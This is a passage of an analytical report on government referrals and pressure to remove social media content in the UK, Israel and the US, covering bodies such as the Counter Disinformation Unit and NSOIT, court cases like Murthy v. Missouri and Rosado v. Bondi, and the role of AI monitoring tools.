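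In her other example, people damaged mobile phone masts in early 2020 after false claims linked 5G networks to Covid-19, and the unit worked with platforms to update their policies on such claims. Storey explains that it also encouraged companies to develop their terms whenever these did not cover a new problem. In November 2020 two cabinet ministers met the main companies, which promised to respond faster to flagged content. Officials were therefore helping to shape the rules under which they reported posts, so those rules were only partly the platforms' own.

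### What the unit recorded, and how often platforms agreed

Silkie Carlo directs Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that has campaigned against the unit since 2021. Her evidence to the inquiry, Carlo (2024), is partisan, but much of it rests on official documents. Some came from the group's freedom-of-information requests and others from subject access requests, which people can use to get the personal data an organisation holds on them.

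A May 2020 report by the unit noted that posts by David Davis, a Conservative MP who had questioned the modelling behind the lockdown, were "highly critical of the government". Another listed people who had shared a newspaper article about compulsory booster vaccinations and described their apparent attitudes to vaccines.

The unit also employed Logically, a company that used AI to follow false stories online. Its three contracts, which ran from January 2021 to August 2023, were worth about £1.93 million. Logically recorded a tweet in which Carlo compared vaccine passports with compulsory vaccination, marked it as a possible breach of Twitter's terms, and told the department that her analysis "distorts facts". It also recorded her colleague's link to a petition against vaccine passports on Parliament's website.

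Storey replies that the unit looked for harmful falsehoods, not criticism of the government, and picked up names only as a by-product. Logically's contract forbade it to monitor individuals. This is a credible account of the searches, since anyone who searches for "vaccine passport" will find Carlo without looking for her. It does not explain why someone, or some software, then treated an argument about policy as a possible breach. Inclusion in a report also did not necessarily mean that a post was referred. The unit's rules exempted Davis's posts from referral, and Carlo does not know whether anyone reported hers to Twitter.

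The government has claimed that platforms found breaches of their terms in over 90% of the posts it referred during the pandemic. But X told Big Brother Watch that 58% of the flags it received from the unit between November 2020 and February 2023 were for posts that broke none of its rules. If both figures are right and cover the same period, X received at most about 17% of the referrals. That limit assumes every other platform upheld every referral, since 58% of 17% is about 10% of the total. The figures may cover different periods, but the government has not published the numbers needed to tell whether both are right.

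It has resisted publishing almost anything else. Big Brother Watch sent at least 20 freedom-of-information requests about the unit, and the departments refused 19 of them in full. MPs asked 19 times how much content the unit had flagged, but got no answer. In September 2023 the Information Commissioner, who regulates such requests, ruled in *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2023) that the public interest favoured disclosure in one of these disputes, and ordered DSIT to release what it had withheld. Carlo credits the commissioner's intervention for the release of details of the unit's staffing and budget.

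The unit seems to have become more cautious. Big Brother Watch's *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) reports that referrals had fallen by 95% since the group published its investigation in January 2023. The group gave no underlying counts, but it wants the unit suspended, so it has little reason to exaggerate the unit's restraint. It also obtained NSOIT's new policy, which forbids staff to target individuals repeatedly and requires ministers' agreement for sustained monitoring of a topic. The policy limits the personal data that staff keep, which is good for privacy but makes it harder for people to find out that the unit recorded their posts.

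### The Faculty system

DSIT has been building an AI system called the Counter Disinformation Data Platform. DSIT's privacy notice, *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023), describes it as a prototype that the culture department had begun. The main supplier is Faculty, a British AI company. *Labour will use AI to snoop on “concerning” social media* (Attenborough, 2025), written for the Free Speech Union, another campaign group, reproduces part of a *Telegraph* report on the system. According to the report, DSIT awarded Faculty £2.3 million to build software that can search for foreign interference, detect deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and "analyse social media narratives". Analysts would use it to "find the most concerning posts" and tell policymakers and operational staff which ones might require action.

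DSIT replied that the system looks only for threats to national security and public safety, that it follows themes rather than individuals, and that platforms decide what to do about any post officials refer. Tests at the time concentrated on foreign influence in elections, but an internal summary noted the tool had "the ability to be pivoted to focus on any priority area".

That flexibility is normal in modern AI. If ministers changed the priority from Russian bots to criticism of a vaccine programme, the same software could probably start ranking the new material almost immediately, which is why the remit needs to be firm. A keyword search returns every post with a given word and leaves the analyst to choose among them, while a system that ranks posts by how concerning they are makes much of that choice itself. Whether a post is "concerning" is a matter of judgement, as with the Boston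 police's "extremist" label, and a better model would not change that.

The documents that would show how far this could go are secret. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request lists 13 documents. The department released all or part of 11, mostly contracts, but withheld all of the "Discovery Report" and the "Product Operating Model", whose titles suggest they would best explain what the tool is for and how staff use it. DSIT argued that hostile actors could use details of the tool's capabilities to refine their techniques, and on security grounds it would neither confirm nor deny that it held anything more.

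The argument is sound for the signals that expose a network of fake accounts. It is weaker for the tool's error rate or the topics it may search for, which would do little to help a foreign intelligence service. The released contracts show that the department hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman to evaluate the project. The public cannot learn from them how many of the posts the tool flags are false, how often it flags lawful political opinion, or how many flagged posts lead to referrals.

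Contracts Finder's *Security and Online Harms Data Management Services* (2026), an official award notice, records a newer contract, under which DSIT is paying Runtime Collective £34,025 for a year's service from 27 February 2026. The company supplies data from a range of social media platforms in a form other software can use. The contract's title matches the name of the directorate that housed the disinformation unit, so the data may well go to NSOIT or the Faculty system, but the notice mentions neither. The price suggests a data subscription rather than a new AI system.

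NSOIT also employs a contractor, Crisp Thinking, to help analyse platforms. NSOIT's privacy notice, DSIT's *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), states that it does not use personal data for automated decisions or profiling. This could be true even if software chose every post an analyst saw, as long as a person decided which ones to refer. In a written answer, *Government Communication Service*, the minister Thomas-Symonds (2025) confirms that the government's communications staff also use commercial AI tools to analyse public posts.

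### Emails to TikTok during the Southport unrest

On 29 July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and riots broke out in many towns. On 3 and 4 August, as crowds attacked hotels that housed asylum seekers, NSOIT sent TikTok a series of emails.

The public learned of the emails about a year later, and only because Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the US House of Representatives' judiciary committee, subpoenaed TikTok for messages about its compliance with "foreign censorship laws". The *Telegraph* reported on the emails, and Cook summarised its report for the radio station LBC in *Secretive Whitehall 'spy' unit used by Government to target social media posts*. Jordan was running a political campaign against European and British regulation of American companies,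 but the quotations come from the officials' own messages.

One post the officials raised included a photograph of a refused freedom-of-information request about the location of asylum hotels and described asylum seekers as "undocumented fighting-age males". An official warned of "significant risks" that protests at the hotels would turn violent and reported a "definite sense of urgency" in government. Another message described large volumes of content directed at Muslims and Jews, along with "concerning narratives" that the police were running a "two-tier" system that treated white protesters more harshly than others.

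In the emails, officials asked TikTok how it was dealing with such content, but did not ask it to remove anything. Nobody has shown that TikTok removed a post because of the emails, so critics who called this censorship went further than the evidence. But a company that receives an urgent government message about particular posts during a riot can easily guess what the government wants done about them.

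The officials had good reason to worry about posts on asylum hotels while people were trying to burn some of the hotels down. The remark about two-tier policing is harder to defend. The claim that policing was two-tier was an accusation against the state, and politicians were soon making it too. It may have been unfair and may have made some rioters angrier, but the same is true of much political speech.

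Cook's article contains no reply from the government. Ministers and officials have since defended the work in general terms. In September 2025 Narayan told Parliament that the team's procedures ensured it did not monitor individuals. He gave a fuller defence the following spring, when MPs questioned him in person.

### The hearing of 14 April 2026

The Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026) records a session with Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, and Talitha Rowland, DSIT's director for security and online harms. Most MPs there wanted the government to do more against disinformation, especially from Russia and Iran, so the government's refusal to give figures frustrated people who broadly supported its aims.

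John Whittingdale, a Conservative who had dealt with the old unit as a minister, asked how often NSOIT had flagged content in the past year and what proportion the platforms had removed. "I am afraid I am going to have to frustrate your question," Narayan replied. He said he did not want to reveal the team's capacity or resources to malicious actors. "It is a little difficult in those circumstances to hold you to account," said Emily Thornberry, the Labour MP who chairs the committee.

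Narayan had a point about the number of referrals, which might roughly indicate how many analysts the team has. But the proportion of referred posts that were removed would not reveal the team's size, since it could be the same for a team of five as for a team of 50. Parliament could also see from it how often the platforms agreed with the officials. Carlo points out that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes yearly statistics on the intelligence agencies, whose work is presumably more sensitive.

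Whittingdale then asked for a report to Parliament on the kinds of content the team flags. Narayan offered to write to the committee and brief it regularly, as far as he could without compromising the team's work. No such report to Parliament appears to have followed.

Rowland gave Southport as her example. She said the police dealt with illegal content, but a lot of other content was "legal but clearly extremely harmful". Her team watched which stories were spreading and reported individual posts that broke the platforms' terms. It had seen no specific indicators of foreign interference at the time, so a team with "national security" in its name was dealing with what looked like domestic speech, under the public safety half of its remit.

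She also described an early warning system, in which officials tell a platform that a story is gaining ground elsewhere and, in her paraphrase, "might not be on your platform yet." Unlike a referral, a warning gives the company no post to compare with its rules. It can help the company prepare without singling out any user, but it could also affect far more people than a referral if the company adjusts a classifier to catch the story wherever it appears. Nobody would then have a list of the affected posts, and counts of referrals, such as those behind the 95% fall that Big Brother Watch reported, would not include them.

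Narayan told the committee that Parliament had decided politicians should not dictate the removal of individual posts. The Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on platforms, does not cover most lawful misinformation in the way it covers illegal content. His team, NSOIT, does not dictate removals, but its work is in tension with the principle he described because it asks platforms to review individual lawful posts, an area Parliament chose to leave alone.

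Two days later Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Covid inquiry, published her *Module 4 Report* (Hallett, 2026) on vaccines and treatments. It concluded that the unit had operated in a way that was "lawful, necessary and proportionate", according to *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'* (Starkey, 2026). Storey had used the same words for the test that staff had to apply to their own monitoring, so the finding may be more an endorsement of the unit's rules than a verdict on particular referrals. Big Brother Watch complained in *Covid Inquiry buried evidence of state surveillance* (2026) that the report had left out the group's evidence and that the inquiry had told Carlo she could not publish it herself. The Commons culture committee had called for an independent review in April 2024, but none seems to have followed.

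### Israel's Cyber Unit and the Adalah ruling

Israel has used referrals on a much larger scale. Its Cyber Unit is part of the State Attorney's Office, which prosecutes crimes. Security agencies send the unit posts that they regard as incitement or support for terrorism. If a post appears both to be a crime in Israel and to break the platform's terms, the unit's lawyers ask the platform to remove it. The office calls this voluntary enforcement. It reported about 2,200 referrals in 2016, more than 14,000 in 2018 and almost 20,000 in 2019, and platforms removed the content in roughly nine cases out of ten.

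In 2019 Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court to stop the practice. They argued that no statute authorised it and that officials were treating speech as criminal without a trial or a hearing for the author. The court rejected the petition on 12 April 2021.

Hanan Melcer, who wrote the leading opinion, accepted that the unit needed a source of authority. He found one in section 32 of Israel's Basic Law on the government, which allows the government to carry out tasks that the law has not given to anyone else. This residual power cannot justify an infringement of basic rights, which requires a statute under Israeli law. The case therefore depended on whether referrals infringed anyone's freedom of speech.

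Melcer held that the petitioners had not shown that the referrals infringed constitutional rights. They had not identified anyone whom the unit had harmed, and some of the accounts might have belonged to bots or to foreigners without constitutional rights in Israel. Above all, the platforms made their own decisions, so the petitioners had not proved that the referrals caused the removals. He nevertheless suggested that parliament consider regulating the practice in detail.

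The finding on causation also settled the question of authority. The unit has no statute that would allow it to infringe rights. It can rely on the residual power only if the platform's decision breaks the link between the official and the removal, so that the official has infringed no right. The court put the burden of proof on the petitioners, who were badly placed to meet it because the unit did not publish its referrals and users did not learn that it had reported them. The secrecy that Adalah complained about therefore helped to defeat its case. Big Brother Watch had the same difficulty in Britain. After taking legal advice, the group put its chances of winning a challenge at "low to none" without a person known to have been affected.

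Referrals increased sharply after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Human Rights Watch reported that the Cyber Unit had sent platforms about 9,500 requests by mid-November, and that the platforms had complied with 94% of them. In April 2025 the news site Drop Site News, citing leaked Meta data, reported that Meta had also complied with 94% of the Israeli government's requests since the attack, removing more than 90,000 posts in about 30 seconds on average. The leaked figures are weaker evidence than official ones. If they are right, Meta's staff are unlikely to have considered most of these requests carefully, and the independent judgement on which Melcer relied may often have been only a quick look or an automated check.

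### Does the freedom to refuse make a referral harmless?

Both governments defend referrals in much the same way. They say that the platform wrote the rules and the user accepted them, that anyone may report a post, that officials sometimes know things a platform does not, and that the company can refuse. Storey even writes that the British unit did not "have any influence over" a platform's decision.

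This argument has some merit. X's figures suggest that it rejected most of the British unit's claims, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply obey. It would also be strange to bar a health official from reporting an advert for a poisonous Covid cure when anyone else could report it.

But Storey's sentence can't be quite right, since the unit would have had no reason to send referrals that had no influence. A referral makes the company look at a post it might never have noticed, and it may also make the company more inclined to remove it. The company's freedom to refuse is relevant only to the second effect. Trusted flagger status exists to strengthen the first. When the company removes a post it would not otherwise have examined, the post comes down because an official found it, even if the company applied its rules impartially.

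A compliance rate of 94% could mean that the Cyber Unit reports only clear violations or that Meta removes almost anything the unit reports, so it doesn't prove that Meta defers to officials. A platform could test for deference by putting a random sample of official referrals into its ordinary queue without telling reviewers who sent them. If, to use hypothetical figures, it normally removed 90% of official referrals but only 60% of those in the sample, the difference of 30 percentage points would be due to the sender. According to Carlo, Meta usually sends governments' requests to specialist teams instead. These teams may be better at spotting a bad request, but they are also more likely to know who made it.

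Platforms have reasons to defer to officials. The British unit referred posts to platforms while its department was preparing a law to regulate them. DSIT now sponsors Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the law, and at the April hearing Narayan said that he and his colleagues had urged Ofcom to go "further and faster" on enforcement. There is no evidence that a British official ever linked a referral to regulation, and an American court would probably look for such a link before it called a request coercive. But a company that expects to negotiate with a department for years may decide that it isn't worth 
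disputing a referral over one user's post.

The larger weakness of the defence is that only the company can refuse the request, even though the speech is someone else's. Balkin argued that platforms in general lose little when they remove one user's post. The user cannot refuse on her own behalf, and without notice she does not know that a request was made.

In Britain, the legal question is whether a referral interferes with freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. If so, the referral must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim. Gavin Millar, a barrister whom Big Brother Watch paid for an opinion, thought many of the pandemic cases were probably unlawful, because suppressing lawful dissent is not a legitimate aim. Hallett's reported finding suggests the opposite. No British court has decided the question, and under present practice a court may never get the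 chance to, because the people with the best claim do not know they have it.

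## United States: when a request to a platform becomes a threat

Since 1963, American courts have held that an official may try to persuade a company to stop carrying someone's speech but may not threaten the company. This rule comes from the First Amendment, which restricts the government and not private companies. A user whose post Facebook removed therefore has no constitutional claim against Facebook. She may have one against an official if she can show that the official coerced Facebook and that she lost the post as a result. The most ambitious lawsuit of this kind failed on causation, and the Supreme Court never ruled on coercion.

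### From a book blacklist to Lloyd's of London

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that blacklisted books and magazines. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Court held that a distributor who stopped selling the listed titles had not done so voluntarily, because he reasonably understood the commission to be threatening him. The Court looked at the commission's authority, what it wrote and how the distributor reacted.

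The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun lobby, offered its members insurance through companies she regulated, and some of those policies broke New York law. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London in February 2018, soon after a gunman murdered 17 students and staff at a school in Parkland, Florida. She raised various breaches unrelated to the NRA, it says, and told them her department would be less interested in pursuing these if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

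All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if the NRA could prove it. A plaintiff must point to conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" and that aims to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can meet that test, as can an open threat. It was no defence that the NRA's insurance was illegal, or that Vullo had pressured business deals rather than speech directly. She remained free to condemn the NRA and to enforce insurance law against it.

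The appeals courts have turned these ideas into a list. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes it as a four-factor test to which judges can add other considerations:

1. the official's choice of words and tone;
2. whether the official has regulatory authority over the company;
3. whether the company perceived a threat;
4. whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

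The appeals court in Vullo's case thought the fourth factor, whether the official mentions adverse consequences, was perhaps the most important. This helps officials who know the test, because they can leave the consequences unstated when a company can work them out for itself. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* argues that the Supreme Court left the boundary between persuasion and coercion unclear, and the history of the case supports this. The appeals court applied its four factors and found legitimate persuasion. The Supreme Court spoke well of the same factors but unanimously reached the opposite result, mainly because it read Vullo's statements together rather than one at a time.

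The appeals court still dismissed the NRA's lawsuit in 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Neither case involved AI or an online platform.

### Which official, which platform, whose post

In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies. They alleged that the government had made platforms suppress posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and a newspaper report on a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. A federal judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, ordered many of the officials to stop pressuring platforms, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of his order. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

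Nobody disputed that officials and platforms had talked often. White House officials publicly and privately urged the companies to do more about false vaccine claims. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, sent them example posts. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, discussed election falsehoods with them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, partly because they could not trace the removals to the officials, so it did not decide whether any of this was coercion.

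To trace a past removal to an official, the Court required the plaintiffs to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed a plaintiff's speech on that topic. Most could not show this. The two states relied on a Louisiana legislator's post about children and the vaccine but never said when Facebook had acted against it. Three doctors complained of restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn, yet the White House messages they cited had gone to Facebook. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed rules on hacked material that he said the FBI had encouraged, but Twitter had acted under its ban on posting intimate images without consent.

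Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest, because her complaint was about Facebook, which the White House had pressed. But the company had begun restricting her posts before almost all the messages in question. The platforms also had their own reasons for restricting posts. Facebook had removed some false health claims since 2018 and deleted posts about supposed Covid cures as early as January 2020, a year before Biden took office.

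Proof of past injury would not have been enough, because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct. The officials' contacts with the platforms were most intense in 2021 and had died down by the time Hines sued. The platforms kept enforcing their Covid policies while the government wound down its pandemic response, so an order against officials would probably not have changed what the companies did. The plaintiffs could not rely on their self-censorship either. The Court repeated that people cannot create standing by harming themselves out of fear of something that may never happen. That rule is an obvious difficulty for the unions challenging immigration agencies' monitoring of social media.

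Barrett's reasoning is sound for a dispute over a single post, but it works badly when officials persuade a company to change a rule. Suppose a platform would have removed a million posts on its own but removes 1.2 million after officials pressure it. The officials have caused 200,000 removals, but each person whose post was removed can show only a one-in-six chance that they caused hers, so no one could prove that an official was more likely than not to blame.

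AI plays a minor role here, and no government AI system was at issue. When a platform uses classifiers to enforce a changed rule, no one has to name the posts to be removed. The more a platform relies on classifiers, the fewer removals a plaintiff can trace in the way the Court required.

Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented. National Review reported that they thought the Court should have reached the First Amendment question and ruled for at least one plaintiff. The majority's approach has a drawback that the dissenters were right to worry about. The plaintiffs had far more evidence than an ordinary user could expect to get, because Doughty had let them demand documents from the government, and they still could not connect their own posts to the officials.

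### The consent decree of March 2026

The case went back to Doughty. President Trump signed an order on his first day in office, in January 2025, declaring that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights" by pressuring platforms. Two of the plaintiffs later joined the government. Jayanta Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health, a defendant in the case, and Martin Kulldorff took a post in the health department.

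The remaining parties settled on 23 March 2026. Their ten-year agreement, the *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, but not the White House or the FBI. The three bodies may not threaten platforms with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove protected speech or reduce its reach, "including through altering their algorithms". They also may not unilaterally direct or veto platforms' moderation decisions.

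The decree covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It protects only posts by the plaintiffs, who are now Hines, Hoft, the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, and the agencies and officials of Missouri and Louisiana acting in their official capacities. It does not protect other residents of the two states, although their states were plaintiffs.

Enforcement is weak too. The plaintiffs must first give the agency at least 15 business days to investigate and fix the problem. If it does not, the judge can order it to withdraw the offending statement and can declare the statement void, but cannot award damages under the decree or have a post restored. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* records that Doughty signed the decree and that the *Washington Post*'s editorial board praised it as an example that future litigants could "throw back in the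 government's face". Future litigants can quote the decree, but only the parties can enforce it.

Officials may still give platforms information to use as they wish and say that a post is false, as long as they do not attach a threat. Referrals like those the British unit sends would therefore remain lawful, even if they concerned Hines's own posts. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, goes further and says the decree preserves the agencies' right to do what they did. The plaintiffs would reject that because they say the agencies did make threats. No court has finally decided whether they did.

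### The Global Engagement Center and two more settlements

The State Department's Global Engagement Center had the job of countering foreign propaganda abroad. Two conservative news sites, *The Daily Wire* and *The Federalist*, sued the department together with Texas. They objected to the centre's support for NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate the reliability of news outlets and had rated the two sites poorly. The plaintiffs argued that advertisers used such ratings, so the government had helped to reduce the sites' income and audience.

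The documented support is modest. DiResta reports that the Global Disinformation Index won $100,000 in a 2021 competition run by the centre, and that the centre listed NewsGuard in Disinfo Cloud, an online directory of tools. The plaintiffs also pointed to centre-funded videos and posts that promoted NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard declared that none of its State Department money had paid for ratings of American outlets. The plaintiffs acknowledged this but said the promotion was enough to make the government responsible.

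After *Murthy*, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that a grant or an advert led to a rating, that the rating led to an advertiser's decision, and that the decision led to a publisher's loss. They had got past the government's motion to dismiss and were still collecting evidence when the Trump administration settled in April 2026. The centre had already shut down after Congress cut off its funding in late 2024, and the State Department had closed its successor in April 2025.

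This decree is much broader than the one in *Murthy*. Until 31 January 2036, the State Department may not use, fund, promote or help develop tools intended to suppress, demonetise, downgrade or "fact-check" the protected speech of Americans or American media. It must train staff in 2030 and 2035 and send the media plaintiffs an annual letter on its compliance. It may still counter foreign threats, including with tools that trace the source of foreign governments' content. AI had no established role in the dispute, but the ban would presumably cover a classifier built to push American news sites down a feed.

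In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a third settlement, with a plaintiff named Berenson who alleged that the Biden administration had induced Twitter to suppress his speech. The announcement gave no terms and did not mention AI. Its headline called the coercion "alleged", but in the text Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, stated that the Biden administration had used its power over social media to "kick conservatives off Twitter completely".

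None of the three settlements proves that the government censored anyone. The *Murthy* decree states that it is not evidence or an admission about any allegation, and the court in the *Daily Wire* case never ruled on the merits. Missouri's attorney general nevertheless announced that the *Murthy* decree "acknowledges" censorship by the Biden administration. The passage she relied on only recites the plaintiffs' allegations, which concern Covid-19, the 2020 election and the laptop report. Platforms suppressed that report a month before the election, when Trump was president.

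The 2026 settlements do not show that the government feared losing. Defendants usually make concessions for that reason, but the officials who signed for the government agreed with the plaintiffs and wanted a document saying so. The settlements also do not clear the Biden administration, whose former officials had no say in them.

### Was there a censorship campaign?

Those who believe the government threatened the platforms can cite more than the settlements. Officials publicly described their work with the platforms and, the plaintiffs say, openly threatened companies that did not comply. Three appeals judges who read the record found that "unrelenting pressure" from certain officials had probably succeeded in suppressing millions of posts. Even Barrett accepted that the government had played a role in at least some of the platforms' choices. Those who hold this view think it naive to expect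 a written threat, because executives who get a call from the White House know it can support or oppose new regulation of their company.

Sceptics reply that the platforms already had policies against the same falsehoods, often used their own judgement and had commercial reasons to act. The Supreme Court also said that many of Doughty's findings of fact, on which the appeals court had relied, appeared to be "clearly erroneous". And public health officials would be failing in their job if they said nothing while people read that a vaccine would kill them. DiResta argues much of this case well, but she is not neutral, because she used to work at Stanford on research into election falsehoods, and critics regard that research as part of the campaign.

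The record supports something between these accounts. Officials pressed the platforms hard in 2021, and this probably had some effect on the platforms' rules. It remains undecided whether the pressure amounted to a threat and how many posts the platforms removed because of it. Evidence that might have helped settle these questions never came out. In November 2024 Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to seek more documents to verify their standing, but the court put this on hold in February 2025, and the settlement ended it.

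### Officials who took the credit

In October 2025 the Trump administration provided a clearer example. Kassandra Rosado, who owns a jewellery business, had set up a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" that January for local people to tell one another where immigration agents were operating. It grew rapidly after ICE increased enforcement in Chicago in September. Mark Hodges ran Eyes Up, an app for storing and viewing videos of ICE operations. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the free speech group that represents them both, says in *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al* that Hodges and his moderators reviewed every video before it appeared.

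The pressure began with a better-known app, ICEBlock, which alerted users to agents within five miles. In July 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said on Fox News that its developer had "better watch out", according to the complaint described in Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos* (2026). On 2 October she told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had done so. Apple removed several similar apps at about the same time, including Eyes Up, which it had examined and approved a month earlier. On 14 October Facebook disabled Rosado's group, which had more than 80,000 members. Bondi claimed credit on X, and Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, confirmed that the Justice Department was behind the removal.

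Apple told ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, that the app broke its rules on "objectionable" and "mean-spirited" content. But it said publicly that it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks, according to *Social media as state media* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026). If Bondi had kept quiet, Hodges would have heard only about the rule on mean-spirited content and might never have known whom to sue.

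Bondi argued that ICEBlock put agents in danger. That is a serious concern about a service that shows where agents currently are, and it applies to some extent to Rosado's group, but it is a poor argument against Eyes Up, which kept a record of what agents had already done.

Rosado and Hodges's company sued Bondi and Noem in February 2026. On 17 April Judge Jorge Alonso held that the officials had probably violated the First Amendment, a ruling quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment in Getting Apple and Google to Block* (2026). His main reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*, was that the officials had demanded the removals and hinted that Apple and Facebook might face prosecution if they refused.

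These plaintiffs succeeded where Hines had failed because the attorney general can prosecute companies, she spoke of a demand, and the companies acted within days or hours of hearing from her department. She also claimed credit for the Facebook group's removal, which tied her directly to it. The link is less direct for Eyes Up, because her statement to Fox named only ICEBlock, but Apple had approved Eyes Up a month earlier, which makes it hard to believe that the company had simply noticed a breach of its rules. Nobody has shown that AI found the group or the app, or helped anyone decide to remove them, and the whole episode took only a few messages and some television appearances.

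Alonso issued his order on 5 May. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars the officials, and anyone acting for them, from demanding that Facebook or Apple suppress the group or the app or "continue to suppress" them. It also bars them from threatening either company for restoring the group or the app. The government's lawyers had seven days to send the order to both companies, including every person there whom officials had contacted about the removals.

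The order did not require either company to restore anything. Neither was a party to the case, and the First Amendment does not oblige a private company to carry anyone's speech. Forcing Facebook to host the group would probably have raised another constitutional problem, since publishers have a right to choose what they publish. The plaintiffs won a chance for the companies to decide again, with a court's assurance that these officials could not punish the companies for their decision. But a company that expects to need the administration's goodwill on other matters may still prefer not to restore what it removed.

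The court docket listed no appeal up to early October. The government tried instead to have the case dismissed, and Alonso refused on 4 August. On 12 November the government agreed to a permanent injunction, as FIRE's *VICTORY* announced the next day. The two sides had been due to finish exchanging evidence on 20 November, so the agreement may have spared the government from disclosing exactly what its officials said to Apple and Facebook. Those messages could still become public, because EFF, which represents Aaron in a separate lawsuit over ICEBlock, has also sued for the government's communications under the Freedom of Information Act.

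The injunction in *Rosado* is also an agreement, but it means more than the *Murthy* decree because the officials gave in only after they had fought the case and a judge had ruled against them on contested evidence. The Justice Department filed its opposition to Rosado's request for an injunction on 23 March, the same date as the decree in which the government accepted that it may not threaten platforms over protected speech. Calvert (2026), in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, criticizes a similar inconsistency, in that Trump's order of January 2025 condemned the practice that Bondi and Noem then took up. The *Murthy* decree would not have helped Rosado or Hodges, because it does not bind the Justice Department, cover Apple's App Store or protect anyone other than the *Murthy* plaintiffs.

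In June 2026 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a more general remedy called the JAWBONE Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) says the bill would let people and platforms sue for damages, though not punitive ones, and would set up a portal where the government reports its communications about platforms' content decisions. Wyden argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights Against Government* that ordinary people cannot count on companies to resist pressure on their behalf. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *JAWBONE Act*, adds that it would cover pressure on companies that provide AI systems.

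The portal may matter more than the damages, because a plaintiff would still have to trace the removal of her post to an official. A public log with dates and topics would provide the evidence that most of the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. The bill was still in committee when PolicyRisk described it.

### TikTok changes hands

A government can also influence a platform by deciding who may own it. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. Supporters of the law feared that the Chinese government could use its influence over ByteDance to shape what Americans saw. In January 2026 a consortium led by the software company Oracle took over TikTok's US operations. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, is a prominent supporter of President Trump.

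Within days, users said that TikTok was suppressing criticism of ICE, whose operation in Minneapolis had just left two American citizens dead. Legum and colleagues collected several complaints. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, recorded a video disputing the government's claim that agents could enter homes without a judge's warrant, and nine hours later it was still "under review". The comedian Megan Stalter and Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, were among those who said they could not upload similar videos or that the algorithm seemed to be hiding them. Some users could not send private messages containing "Epstein", the name of the late sex offender whose links to powerful people had become a political issue.

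TikTok blamed the upload problems on an outage at an American data centre. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, said he would have the explanation investigated. Legum and colleagues concluded, before any result was available, that large technology companies had become "an arm of the state".

The sale and the failure of some uploads are established. The complaints do not establish that anyone at TikTok chose to suppress criticism of ICE, and they contain no evidence that an official asked for it. An outage would explain a stuck video as well as censorship would, and people who had just posted about ICE, under an owner they distrusted, were likely to suspect censorship. An outage is a less plausible explanation for the blocking of messages that contained one particular name, though a badly configured spam filter might have blocked them. TikTok could resolve much of this uncertainty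 by publishing the upload failure rates in those hours for videos about ICE and for all other videos.

AI matters more to this dispute than to any of the others because TikTok's recommendation system determines most of what its users see. Whoever controls that system can reduce the audience for a subject without removing any videos. If an owner did so out of sympathy with the administration, a court would have no government demand to examine under the four factors. Users would receive no notice either, and a suppressed video would look much like an unpopular one.

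## India: a government portal for removal orders

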